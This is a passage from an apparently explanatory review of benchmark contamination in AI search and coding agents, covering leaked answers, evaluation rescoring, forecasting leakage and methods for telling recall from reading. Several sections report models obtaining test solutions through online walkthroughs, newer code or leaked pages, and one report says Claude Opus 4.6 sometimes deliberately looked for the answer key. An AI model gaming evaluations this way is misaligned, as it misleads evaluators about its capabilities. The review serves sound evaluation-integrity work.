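| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the gap on HLE-149 between the full score (24.8%) and the score on questions with no flagged address (20.8%).

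The counts behind those percentages make the estimate look weak. The agent answered 16 of the 77 unflagged questions correctly and 21 of the 72 flagged ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It found explicit answers to only three questions and got all three right. Without those answers, its score would have fallen by at most 2 points, to 22.8%. The rest of the gap comes from questions where the search returned a suspicious address but the researchers detected no leaked answer.

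### Are leaked questions as hard as the rest?

The 4% estimate also assumes that flagged and unflagged questions are equally difficult. In the researchers' own results, the agent did worse on flagged questions in both MedQA and MedMCQA, which is evidence against this assumption. It did worse still, at 61.7%, on the 115 MedMCQA questions where it found the wording but not the answer.

Seeing a question a second time is unlikely to do that much harm. More plausibly, an agent searches for longer when it is stuck, and so has more chances to run into copies of the test. If so, leaked questions are harder than average, and comparing them with the rest understates how much the leaks helped. On other tests, the same comparison could overstate the help, for example if the most widely copied questions are also the easiest.

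Leaving out the 507 MedMCQA questions with leaked answers would lower the agent's score from about 87% to about 85%. Treating that difference as the inflation assumes that, without the leak, the agent would do as well on those questions as on the rest. If it would have missed many of them, the real inflation could be well above 2 points. Wang and colleagues could test the assumption with data they already have, by comparing the agent's accuracy on the two groups with search turned off. Blocking the leaking pages and running the same questions again, as Han and colleagues did, avoids the assumption.

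The evidence that explicit answers help is stronger. Wang and colleagues used a survival model to estimate how an event changes the chance of reaching the correct answer at each later step. After an explicit leak, that chance was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high, depending on the test. After a flagged address alone, it was lower on five of the six tests.

Frequent leaks do not always inflate a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks had little room to raise its score. Valyu, an agent that searches selected professional sources, had no leaks on the same questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles that Valyu can search, the paper reports Valyu's leakage rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another. An evaluator therefore cannot call a search tool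 free of leaks without knowing where the test's questions came from.

### Solutions found during coding and security tests

Agents that write and run code can also find published solutions, which Hamin and Edelman call "solution contamination" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for such cases, and people checked the successful ones.

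Cybench is a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent must find a secret string. The challenges come from past competitions, and contestants often publish walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI found four runs in which a model solved a challenge using material from the internet, three with GPT-5 and one with o3. These runs made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

Agents tested on SWE-bench Verified must fix real bugs in public software, and most of these bugs have long since been fixed in newer versions. In two of 498 tasks, o3 read the newer code and used it. Those two cases made up 0.1% of the logs across all the models tested. Both figures are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. They also come from models that are now more than a year old. The rates may have risen since, because on Cybench only the newer and more capable models succeeded in this way.

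CAISI's set-up made some of this possible. It had left internet access on during SWE-bench so that agents could install software, and its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up walkthroughs. Switching off the internet would not have kept out all outside material. Agents found one Cybench solution in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible to them, and the software supplied for SWE-bench can include a record of later changes. Claude Opus 4 looked at some of those changes, though CAISI found no case in which it saw the official fix for the task it was working on.

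### Rescoring Claude Opus 4.6

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first gave a score of 83.97%. Anthropic later ran an improved check of the transcripts, which flagged three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. It marked all three wrong:

1,063 ÷ 1,266 = 83.97%

(1,063 − 3) ÷ 1,266 = 83.73%

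Anthropic also reported a score for a multi-agent version, in which one copy of the model gives search tasks to others. The new check flagged 11 of its answers. This time Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and the system answered eight correctly. Its total fell from 1,099 (86.81%) to 1,096 (86.57%).

Both scores fell by three answers, but under different rules. Marking all 11 flagged multi-agent answers wrong would have left 1,088 correct, or 85.94%. The choice of rule therefore affects the score more than the 0.24-point correction itself. It also changes the multi-agent system's lead over the other version, which is 2.8 points on the published scores but would be 2.2 if both lost every flagged answer.

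Marking an answer wrong assumes the model would have failed without the leak, which was false for most of the 11. Running the question again tests that assumption but gives the model another attempt, which may succeed partly by luck. Several reruns would give a fairer estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, Anthropic found that only five of 11 flagged multi-agent answers stayed correct, so a rule of thumb from one model may not suit another.

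The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes found leaked answers by accident and sometimes deliberately looked for the answer key. Evaluators of such a model have to plan for deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards as well as for accidental exposure to answers.

### What the remedies cost

A blocklist stops an agent from opening particular addresses. It takes little effort to set up and leaves the rest of the web available, but it covers only the sites the evaluator knows about. It can also block useful material, since a site like GitHub holds documentation as well as copied tests.

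Test designers sometimes add a canary string, distinctive text that helps developers keep the test out of their training data. Others make users register before downloading the questions. Han and colleagues found copies that third parties had uploaded without the registration step, in some cases with the canary string removed. They recommend several overlapping filters, since no single filter catches everything.

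A frozen document collection removes the live web from a test. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, uses 100,195 saved documents instead, so every agent searches the same material. o3 proposed supporting pages for each question, and fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages contained enough evidence to reach the answers. The benchmark kept only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and dropped the rest, mostly because pages could not be saved or the evidence was incomplete. The remaining questions may be easier to document than the dropped ones.

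The collection contains only text, so evaluators cannot use it to test how agents handle videos or interactive pages. They also have to choose a search engine for it, and that choice has a large effect on the score. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with an older keyword-based method and 70.1% with a newer one based on a language model. A score on a frozen collection therefore depends on both the agent and the search method.

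With no documents, GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 19.5%, while most of the other models scored below 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two models may have trained on BrowseComp, and freezing the document collection cannot prevent that. The two may also have known more or reasoned better than the others, and we cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right. The next section returns to this problem, using a test called LiveBrowseComp.

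An isolated environment limits what an agent can reach, including websites and files. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes coding tests that now run fully offline and security tests that let agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites. CAISI allowed this access in security tests because it had seen agents use the internet legitimately to read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. A complete ban would have made these agents look less capable than they would be in practice.

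Keeping test questions private avoids public copies, but outsiders then cannot check the questions for errors. To test a closed model, the evaluator also has to send the questions to the developer's servers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions from Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data retention policy. As a result, those evaluators had no score for that model.

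In transcript review, the agent searches freely and reviewers look for leaks afterwards. For HLE, Anthropic combined this with a blocklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. The method requires a full transcript, which many commercial agents do not provide. It also adds expense. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on their judging model, compared with $637 on running the agents. CAISI found that its reviewing models were more reliable when they had the intended solution, since they could then recognise an unexpected route to the answer.

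### Forecasting events that have already happened

Researchers who test forecasting face a related problem. Waiting for events to happen can take months or years, so they often use backtesting, in which they choose a past date and ask a model to predict later events whose outcomes the researchers already know. Any page written after that date can reveal the outcome, even if its author didn't know about the test. Evaluators usually try to exclude such pages with a search engine's date filter.

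El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well search engines' date filters keep out later information. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they collected about 100 pages using Google, with results limited to pages from before the question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%.

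Some pages had changed after publication. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Others had a recent headline in a sidebar or showed the wrong date. A page could even reveal an outcome by omission. One timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

To see how much such pages could help, the researchers used the Brier score. For a forecast probability p,

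Brier score = (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The model gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. This shows how far leaks can inflate a result, but it probably overstates the effect in an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose 93 questions for which they knew a page revealed the answer, and they supplied the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that a search would also return.

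Even with better date filters, later information can leak in through search rankings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Today's search engine ranks old pages using what people have cared about since. An older or simpler search method would reduce this bias but return worse results.

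The choice of questions can leak information too. In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had this kind of flaw. They recommend using a question only if every possible outcome could have been known by the time of the test.

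The model's weights are another source of later information. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date after which a model is supposed to know nothing about events, but this date is approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping once its prompt stated a later cutoff. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months or using only events after the model's release.

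*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four safeguards against leaks through search: a date filter, a language model that discards pages with later content, tools that return only data from before the chosen date, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. But discarding pages can itself introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that an updated article may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. Removing it hides misleading evidence that the forecaster would have seen at the time.

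Evaluators can also look for leaks in the forecast itself. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's stated reasons into claims and works out when the information in each one became available. This can catch a model that cites a later event, but not one that relies on a later event without mentioning it.

### Does exclusion have to be complete?

Evaluators can probably never exclude all outside material. Blocklists miss unknown copies, date filters miss updated pages, and transcript reviewers miss some leaks, as Anthropic's second check showed. More capable agents are also better at finding what evaluators overlook. Isolating the computer does not help if the answer is already in the model's weights. A search test also needs some pages that contain the answer, so evaluators cannot remove them all.

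Outside material is easier to keep out of a frozen collection, because an evaluator can search every document for the test's questions and remove exact copies, although reworded ones are harder to find. Leakage from the live web and training data is harder to prevent, but an evaluator can tolerate some of it if its effect on the score is known. Han and colleagues measured this effect for one website in their reruns.

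Measuring leakage from training is harder, because removing part of a model's training data means retraining the model. A common check in forecasting compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, a pattern evaluators usually read as leakage. This is probably because a model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie also prove that evaluators cannot distinguish this effect from leakage using scores alone, however many questions they ask.

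They offer two ways to separate them. One looks at events just before and just after the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error suggests leakage. The other uses a second model whose training ended before any of the events in the test:

inflation = (rise in the tested model's error) − (rise in the second model's error)

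Each rise is the change in average error from events before the tested model's cutoff to events after it. If the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 and the second model's by 0.04, leakage accounts for about 0.01. This works only if both models' knowledge goes out of date in the same way. If the second model is too weak to show this effect, the leakage will look larger than it is.

Small leaks can matter more than they seem to. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score is 0.16. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score improves to 0.04. That is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome for sure.

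Zhang and Stadie deliberately trained leaks into copies of a model. Their methods detected these leaks and found none in a clean copy. They then examined five leading models that had looked suspicious on the ordinary before-and-after comparison, and found no significant leakage around the cutoffs they tested. Their methods could have missed small leaks, but the result shows that an evaluator need not discard a backtest just because it fails the ordinary check.

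How much leakage is tolerable depends on the claim. Three doubtful answers out of 1,266 hardly change an average. But a claim that a model can solve a particular security challenge may depend on one run, and it would be invalid if the model found a walkthrough during that run.

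## Can behaviour reveal which source an answer came from?

A complete transcript shows which pages a model opened, but not whether its answer came from them. An evaluator who cannot inspect the model's internals can still change what the model reads and check whether its answers change.

### Asking with and without the page

The simplest test is to ask the same question with and without a page and compare the probability of an answer a:

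Δ(a) = P(a | question, context) − P(a | question)

Suppose a model assigns "Oasis" a probability of 0.05 when it is given only the question and 0.95 when it is also given a page about the club. Δ is 0.90, so the page accounts for nearly all of the final probability. If the probability instead rises from 0.90 to 0.98, Δ is only 0.08. The model may still have copied the name from the page, but the comparison cannot show this, because the model would probably have given the same answer without the page.

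Δ covers one answer at a time. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a persuasion score that covers all of them:

ψ = Σ P(a | question, context) · ln [P(a | question, context) ÷ P(a | question)]

The sum runs over every possible answer, and a score of 0 means the page changed nothing. If "Oasis" and "anything else" are the only possibilities, the first example scores 2.65 and the second 0.05. The score doesn't show which way the answers moved, so a page that moved the model from "Oasis" to "the Clash" could score just as high as one that corrected it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that measures how far a page moves the model's answers towards a chosen target.

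If a model's developer does not reveal these probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them by asking many times. *KScope* does this with 20 paraphrases of each question and 100 answers in total. It then runs up to four statistical tests in order:

1. Are most of the answers invalid, for example refusals?
2. Do the valid answers look like random guesses?
3. Which answers stand out from the rest?
4. Is one of those clearly more common than the other?

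The outcome is one of five labels: consistently correct, consistently wrong, conflicted with the right answer among those the model favours, conflicted without it, or no knowledge. Rerunning the tests with a page in the prompt shows whether the page changed the label.

A single measure of uncertainty would miss some of these differences. For example, a model that splits its answers 45/45/10 between three options has two equally common answers, while one that splits them 60/20/20 has a single most common answer. Yet entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is about 1.37 bits in both cases.

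However, the labels are fairly lenient. A model that gives the right answer 70 times and the same wrong answer 30 times counts as consistently correct. The researchers also gave models three answer options for every question, so the models had some help even in the test without a page.

### Altering the page

The other comparison uses counterfactual context. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes a common way to make it, which is to replace the name that answers the question with another name of the same type throughout the passage.

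The table applies both comparisons to the Boardwalk question, using invented probabilities.

| | True page, naming Oasis | False page, naming Happy Mondays |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact: P("Oasis") is 0.90 without a page | P("Oasis") rises to 0.98, so Δ = +0.08. **Nothing can be inferred**, because memory and page agree. | P("Oasis") falls to 0.15, so Δ = −0.75. "Oasis" would come from memory and "Happy Mondays" from the page. |
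| Unknown fact: P("Oasis") is 0.05 without a page | P("Oasis") rises to 0.95, so Δ = +0.90. "Oasis" almost certainly comes from the page. | P("Happy Mondays") rises from 0.02 to 0.93, so Δ = +0.91. "Happy Mondays" comes from the page, and "Oasis" would be a guess or a fact that the first test missed. |

The marked cell describes a common situation, since search tools often return correct pages about well-known facts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing methods for tracing answers to passages fail when the passage overlaps with the model's knowledge. Some researchers look for signals inside the model that could distinguish the two sources in these cases.

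A model's mistakes can also show which source it used. If a model reliably gives the wrong answer "the Stone Roses" from memory and then reads a page with the correct answer, its next answer shows whether it used its memory or the page, and testers don't have to alter the page. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) sorts questions by whether the model's memory and the page are each right or wrong.

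Researchers often summarise the results of counterfactual tests as a memorisation ratio:

M = answers from memory ÷ (answers from memory + answers from the page)

A model that follows a false page may still have stored the right fact, so a model with a ratio of zero could still know every fact in the test. The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source. If a model declines to answer 80 out of 100 questions, the ratio describes only the other 20.

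How the false page is written also matters. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares two sets of earlier results. Models answered from memory about 47% of the time when researchers swapped names in existing passages, but followed fluent, purpose-written passages about 96% of the time. He suggests that a swapped name clashes with the rest of the passage, making it less believable. The two sets of results are three years apart, so changes in the models could explain part of the gap.

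*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more basic objection that these tests confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict between sources. It instead builds pairs of examples in which only one source is available at a time.

Outright disagreements are also less common in real search results. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) compared 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, mostly from web searches, with two artificial datasets. About half of the retrieved evidence took no clear position or was not enough to judge the claim. They found that artificial datasets exaggerate both how much models use context and how often they resist it. A counterfactual test can therefore identify the source of an answer within the test, but it does not reliably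 show how often a deployed model relies on the context it is given.

### Training a model to give two answers

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) tried to make T5 models separate the sources themselves by training them to write two answers to each question, one labelled as coming from the page and the other from memory. The training data paired questions with four kinds of context: the original page, a counterfactual page, an unrelated page, and no page at all. When the page was unrelated or missing, the correct page-based answer was "unanswerable".

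On 1,365 counterfactual pages, the 11-billion-parameter version's page answer was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model trained in the ordinary way. Its two answers were identical for only 18.5% of these pages. That figure was 99.7% when the training data had no counterfactual pages, and 92.5% when it had counterfactual pages but no unrelated or missing ones.

It is less clear that the second answer comes from memory. During training, the target for that answer was always the dataset's correct answer, whether or not T5 had stored it. When the page was true, the model could get both answers right by copying from the page, and it probably learned to do so. On true pages the two answers matched 93.6% of the time. But a T5 model of the same size, tested without pages by Roberts and colleagues, answered only about 35% of questions from the same collection correctly. The test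 sets differ, but a gap this large suggests that the "memory" answer often came from the page. The label is therefore least reliable when the two sources agree, which is when an evaluator most needs it.

### Does the page suppress memory?

Later studies of how well models follow instructions about which source to use seem at first to conflict. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, found that models could not fully suppress their memory when told to. They counted a model as believing something only if it gave the same answer to every wording of a question. They then wrote or selected pages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that believed a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible page gave the gravity of Mars as the cause, and the absurd page gave a dance party.

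Contradictions between the page and the models' memory had little effect when the task was to copy a sentence from the page, so the models could evidently read the false text. But contradictions made the models less accurate when they were told to answer only from the page, and also when they were told to ignore the page and answer from memory. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the memory task fell from 89.2% without a conflict to 33.7% with a plausible false page.

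The effect of plausibility is less settled. In the first version of the study, three models with about 7 billion parameters handled plausible contradictions better than absurd ones. In the later version, which included more models, the opposite was true for answers from memory and for questions with two conflicting pages.

Sun and colleagues also found that a model's beliefs can distort its grading. GPT-4o marked an answer wrong because it repeated a page's harmful advice about toothache, although GPT-4o was asked only to check the answer against the key. In a counterfactual test, such a grader might reject "Happy Mondays" even when the page supports that answer. Evaluators can reduce the risk by matching answers against the two expected names.

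Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, seem to find the reverse, that context suppresses memory. Their benchmark, EchoQA, uses only facts that a model has already recalled correctly. They then add text that supports the fact, contradicts it, is unrelated to it, or supplies another fact needed for the answer. In an example of the last kind, the added text says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the model must remember that the Earth is spherical to give the shape of Z-man's home planet.

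Although the basic instruction told models to combine the text with their own knowledge, few models apart from OpenAI's o1 kept to their memory in more than 10% of cases when the text contradicted a stored fact. On one set of factual questions, all of which GPT-4o had answered before, it chose "unknown" 50.4% of the time when the prompt contained irrelevant documents. This fell to 0.5% when it was told to first write down what it knew. The facts were still available, so an auditor who left irrelevant documents in the prompt could have recorded many of these facts as missing.

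Useful text sometimes had the same suppressing effect. On biology questions that needed both sources, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36.5% of the time with no text and 59.9% with text that supplied half of the answer. For o1, however, the figure fell from 65.8% to 46.1%.

The two studies set different tasks, which may explain much of the apparent conflict. Sun and colleagues told models to use one source and counted any influence from the other as an error. Cheng, Pan and colleagues told models to use both, and counted it as an error when a model neglected its memory. A model that mostly follows the supplied text but is sometimes influenced by its memory would do badly in both studies.

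Jeripity Venkata tested this explanation by changing only the instruction given to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models followed a false document almost every time when told to answer only from it, but in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge with the same document in the prompt. The wording of the task therefore has a large effect, although some models still could not ignore the document. Some questions may also have concerned facts the models had not stored, which would have left the document as their only source.

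Models were also less likely to follow a false sentence if they had already answered the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time when it came with the question, but 85.1% of the time when it came after the model's own answer. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.4% and 84.0%. Models followed false sentences more often on obscure facts than on famous ones, and other research suggests that the stated authority of a claim affects which source they follow. An evaluator testing stored knowledge should therefore ask the question before showing the text and tell the model to rely on memory. To test how faithfully a model reads, the evaluator should instead tell it to rely on the text.

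### Search agents that already know the answer

A search agent may suspect the answer before it opens any page. If it first thinks of Oasis, for example, it can search for "Oasis first gig Boardwalk" and find a page that confirms it. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examined how much agents depend on what they already know.

The researchers first tested six models without any search tools on four benchmarks for search agents. Their pass@4 scores (at least one correct answer in four attempts) ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5%. Models answering without search is a greater problem on some older tests. *CMASS* (2026) found that the model Sol answered 89.7% of questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, without retrieval and 94.6% with it.

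These scores show that an agent could have answered without searching, but not why. As *CMASS* points out, the model may have memorised the questions, known the facts or inferred the answers. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp although it is the smallest of the open models tested. General knowledge usually grows with model size, so this score might mean that the model saw the questions in training.

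The scores are also not fully comparable. The GLM and Kimi models reasoned before answering, but DeepSeek V4 Pro had reasoning switched off, so its closed-book score may understate what it can recall.

The second experiment left the search tool on but removed the pages that supported the correct answers. It used the frozen document collection from BrowseComp-Plus, where annotators had marked those pages. The first two columns of figures below are also pass@4 scores, and the last two give the average accuracy across the four attempts.

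| Model | No search | Search, supporting pages removed | Normal search, BrowseComp | Normal search, LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |

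The average fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% when agents could search but the supporting pages were missing. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation.

The result also shows that the with-and-without comparison is ambiguous, because "without" can mean either no search or a search that lacks the supporting pages. With normal search, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. That is 28.5 points above its closed-book score and about 65 points above its score when the supporting pages were missing. The second figure is rough, because the two searches used different tools and document collections. An evaluator who reports how much search contributed should say which baseline was used.

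### Do misleading pages explain the drop?

Many of the pages left in the collection match one clue in a question but lead to the wrong answer, as a page about Sheffield's Boardwalk would. This is because Chen and colleagues built the collection by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, searching the web for each, and keeping many of the results as distractors. Each question has on average about 76 distractors and 6.1 pages of supporting evidence.

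Such pages can make answers worse even when they are accurate. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added true evidence about closely related subjects to search results and found that agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 points at most. The agents could still find the right pages in that experiment, so accuracy may fall further when they cannot.

Distractors may also make a model decline to answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four models passages from the same collection that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Gemma declined to answer 57.8% of the time with these passages, compared with 8.5% with no passages. Qwen3.5 declined 41.8% of the time with them and 2.0% without. The rates for the other two models hardly changed. The two conditions pooled slightly different prompts, but the differences were too small to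 explain such large increases.

This study shows that on-topic pages can turn a confident guess into a refusal, as EchoQA's irrelevant documents did. It included only questions that each model had first answered wrongly, so it cannot show how many correct answers such pages would suppress.

The instructions in *LiveBrowseComp* would have strengthened this effect. Its closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while its default search prompt told them to avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that could have guessed the right answer but found no evidence for it might therefore have withheld it, and the grader would have marked the refusal wrong. Some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% could be the result of agents following the search prompt.

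Evaluators cannot tell these explanations apart using the published averages, but could with a few extra runs. Using the same instruction about guessing in both conditions would remove the difference in prompts. Testing with a search tool that returned only unrelated pages, or nothing, would show how much of the damage comes from near misses. Evaluators could also count refusals separately from wrong answers and check the scratchpads for correct names that the agent considered but dropped.

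### Tracing where each query began

The researchers also examined transcripts, because scores cannot show how an agent reached an answer. They classed a search query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For example, a search for the band Oasis is model-originated if the agent wrote "this could be Oasis" before any search result named it, and retrieval-originated if the agent first saw the name on a page about Manchester clubs.

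For every model examined, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% late in the search. After an agent retrieved supporting evidence, it mentioned that evidence in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

This method is more direct than comparing scores because it follows a single name or fact through a run. But a model-originated query need not come from memory. An agent may combine clues from two pages into a conclusion that neither page states. It may also propose a candidate just to rule it out, as a good human researcher would. An agent that doesn't mention a page may still have used it. Without the same analysis of human searchers, it is hard to say whether a 60% share is too high.

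### Questions about the last 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on recent and obscure facts. They started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and filtered out widely reported events. Each question needs at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones and discarded the question if they found enough. They also rejected any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

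Without search, all eleven models scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper puts the typical drop at 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops ranging from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

Harder questions could also cause such a drop, so the researchers gave both benchmarks to people who had not written the questions. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each set, which is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people. Agents might still find the new questions harder, for example if their search tool covers recent, obscure pages poorly.

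The researchers also argue that the models with the most inflated BrowseComp scores lost the most. The table gives this little support, since MiniMax M2.5 had nearly twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 but a slightly smaller drop (32.4 points compared with 34.1). Rankings on the two benchmarks still had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 for BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With eleven models, that difference could easily be chance.

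An agent that knows a subject well can choose better search terms and recognise a promising page, which is a legitimate part of searching. Recent questions take away this background knowledge as well as the shortcut of confirming a remembered answer, so the drop reflects both losses.

The benchmark only temporarily prevents models from answering from memory. Its facts were new in spring 2026, and models trained since then may have learned them. An evaluator who uses the 335 questions on a newer model should first rerun the closed-book test and replace the questions if the score is no longer close to zero.

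## Can internal measurements tell reading from recall?

When the page and the model's memory both give "Oasis", behavioural tests cannot show which one the model used. But copying and remembering may produce different activations, and several research groups have looked for such differences.

### Subtracting one run from another

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, propose a method they call computational reality monitoring. The name comes from psychology, where reality monitoring is the ability to tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. The method has four steps:

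1. Give the model a task, such as continuing a passage, once with the full passage in its prompt and once without it.
2. At each of 10 to 23 layers, record the activations at the last token in both runs, and subtract one set from the other.
3. Project each difference onto a fixed direction, which reduces it to one number per layer.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers to separate passages that were probably in the training data from passages that probably were not.

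For layer ℓ, the number is

s(ℓ) = [h_page(ℓ) − h_none(ℓ)] · v(ℓ)

where h_page and h_none are the activations with and without the passage, and v is the direction. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If a layer had only two activations, a difference of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) would give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The researchers chose the direction along which the differences varied most in 100 sample passages.

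They tested each of nine models on 250 short Wikipedia passages from the WikiMIA dataset. They measured the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen one from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.778 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.869 | 0.799 |
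| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.840 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Not tested | 0.923 |

Simpler methods, which look only at how predictable the model finds the text, scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Shuffling the labels brought the score back to 0.5, so the classifier was not finding patterns in noise. They also paired each training passage with the most similar passage from the other group, in case the classifier was only recognising familiar topics. In the three models they tested this way, scores changed by less than 0.06.

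### What else the classifier may detect

These checks leave out a difference in dates, which matching passages by topic doesn't remove. The training passages come from before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports this problem in WikiMIA and similar datasets, where simple classifiers that don't use a model can separate training passages from the others better than published methods for detecting training data. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the newer datasets it checked have similar flaws, and recommends running such a classifier first to see what score a method has to beat.

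The labels are also doubtful. All nine models came out in 2024, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia, so the training data may well include many of the "unseen" passages from 2018 onwards. If it includes both groups, the classifier must be separating the passages by something else, such as their age.

The method also failed on another dataset, MIMIR, where three models scored between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's two groups coming from different collections of text, which they say hides the effect of training. This is hard to accept, because passages from different collections should differ in style and subject, which would make them easier to separate. Yu and colleagues describe the unseen group as Wikipedia and patent documents, so the models may have trained on much of that group too. On a dataset of book extracts, the method scored 0.84 to 0.97, but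 there too the groups come from different books.

Some of the scores depend heavily on the set-up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives 0.778 in its main results and 0.957 in a later comparison that also uses WikiMIA. Using the labels to choose the direction raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.825 to 0.969, but the researchers chose that direction using 100 of the 250 test passages, so the gain is probably overstated.

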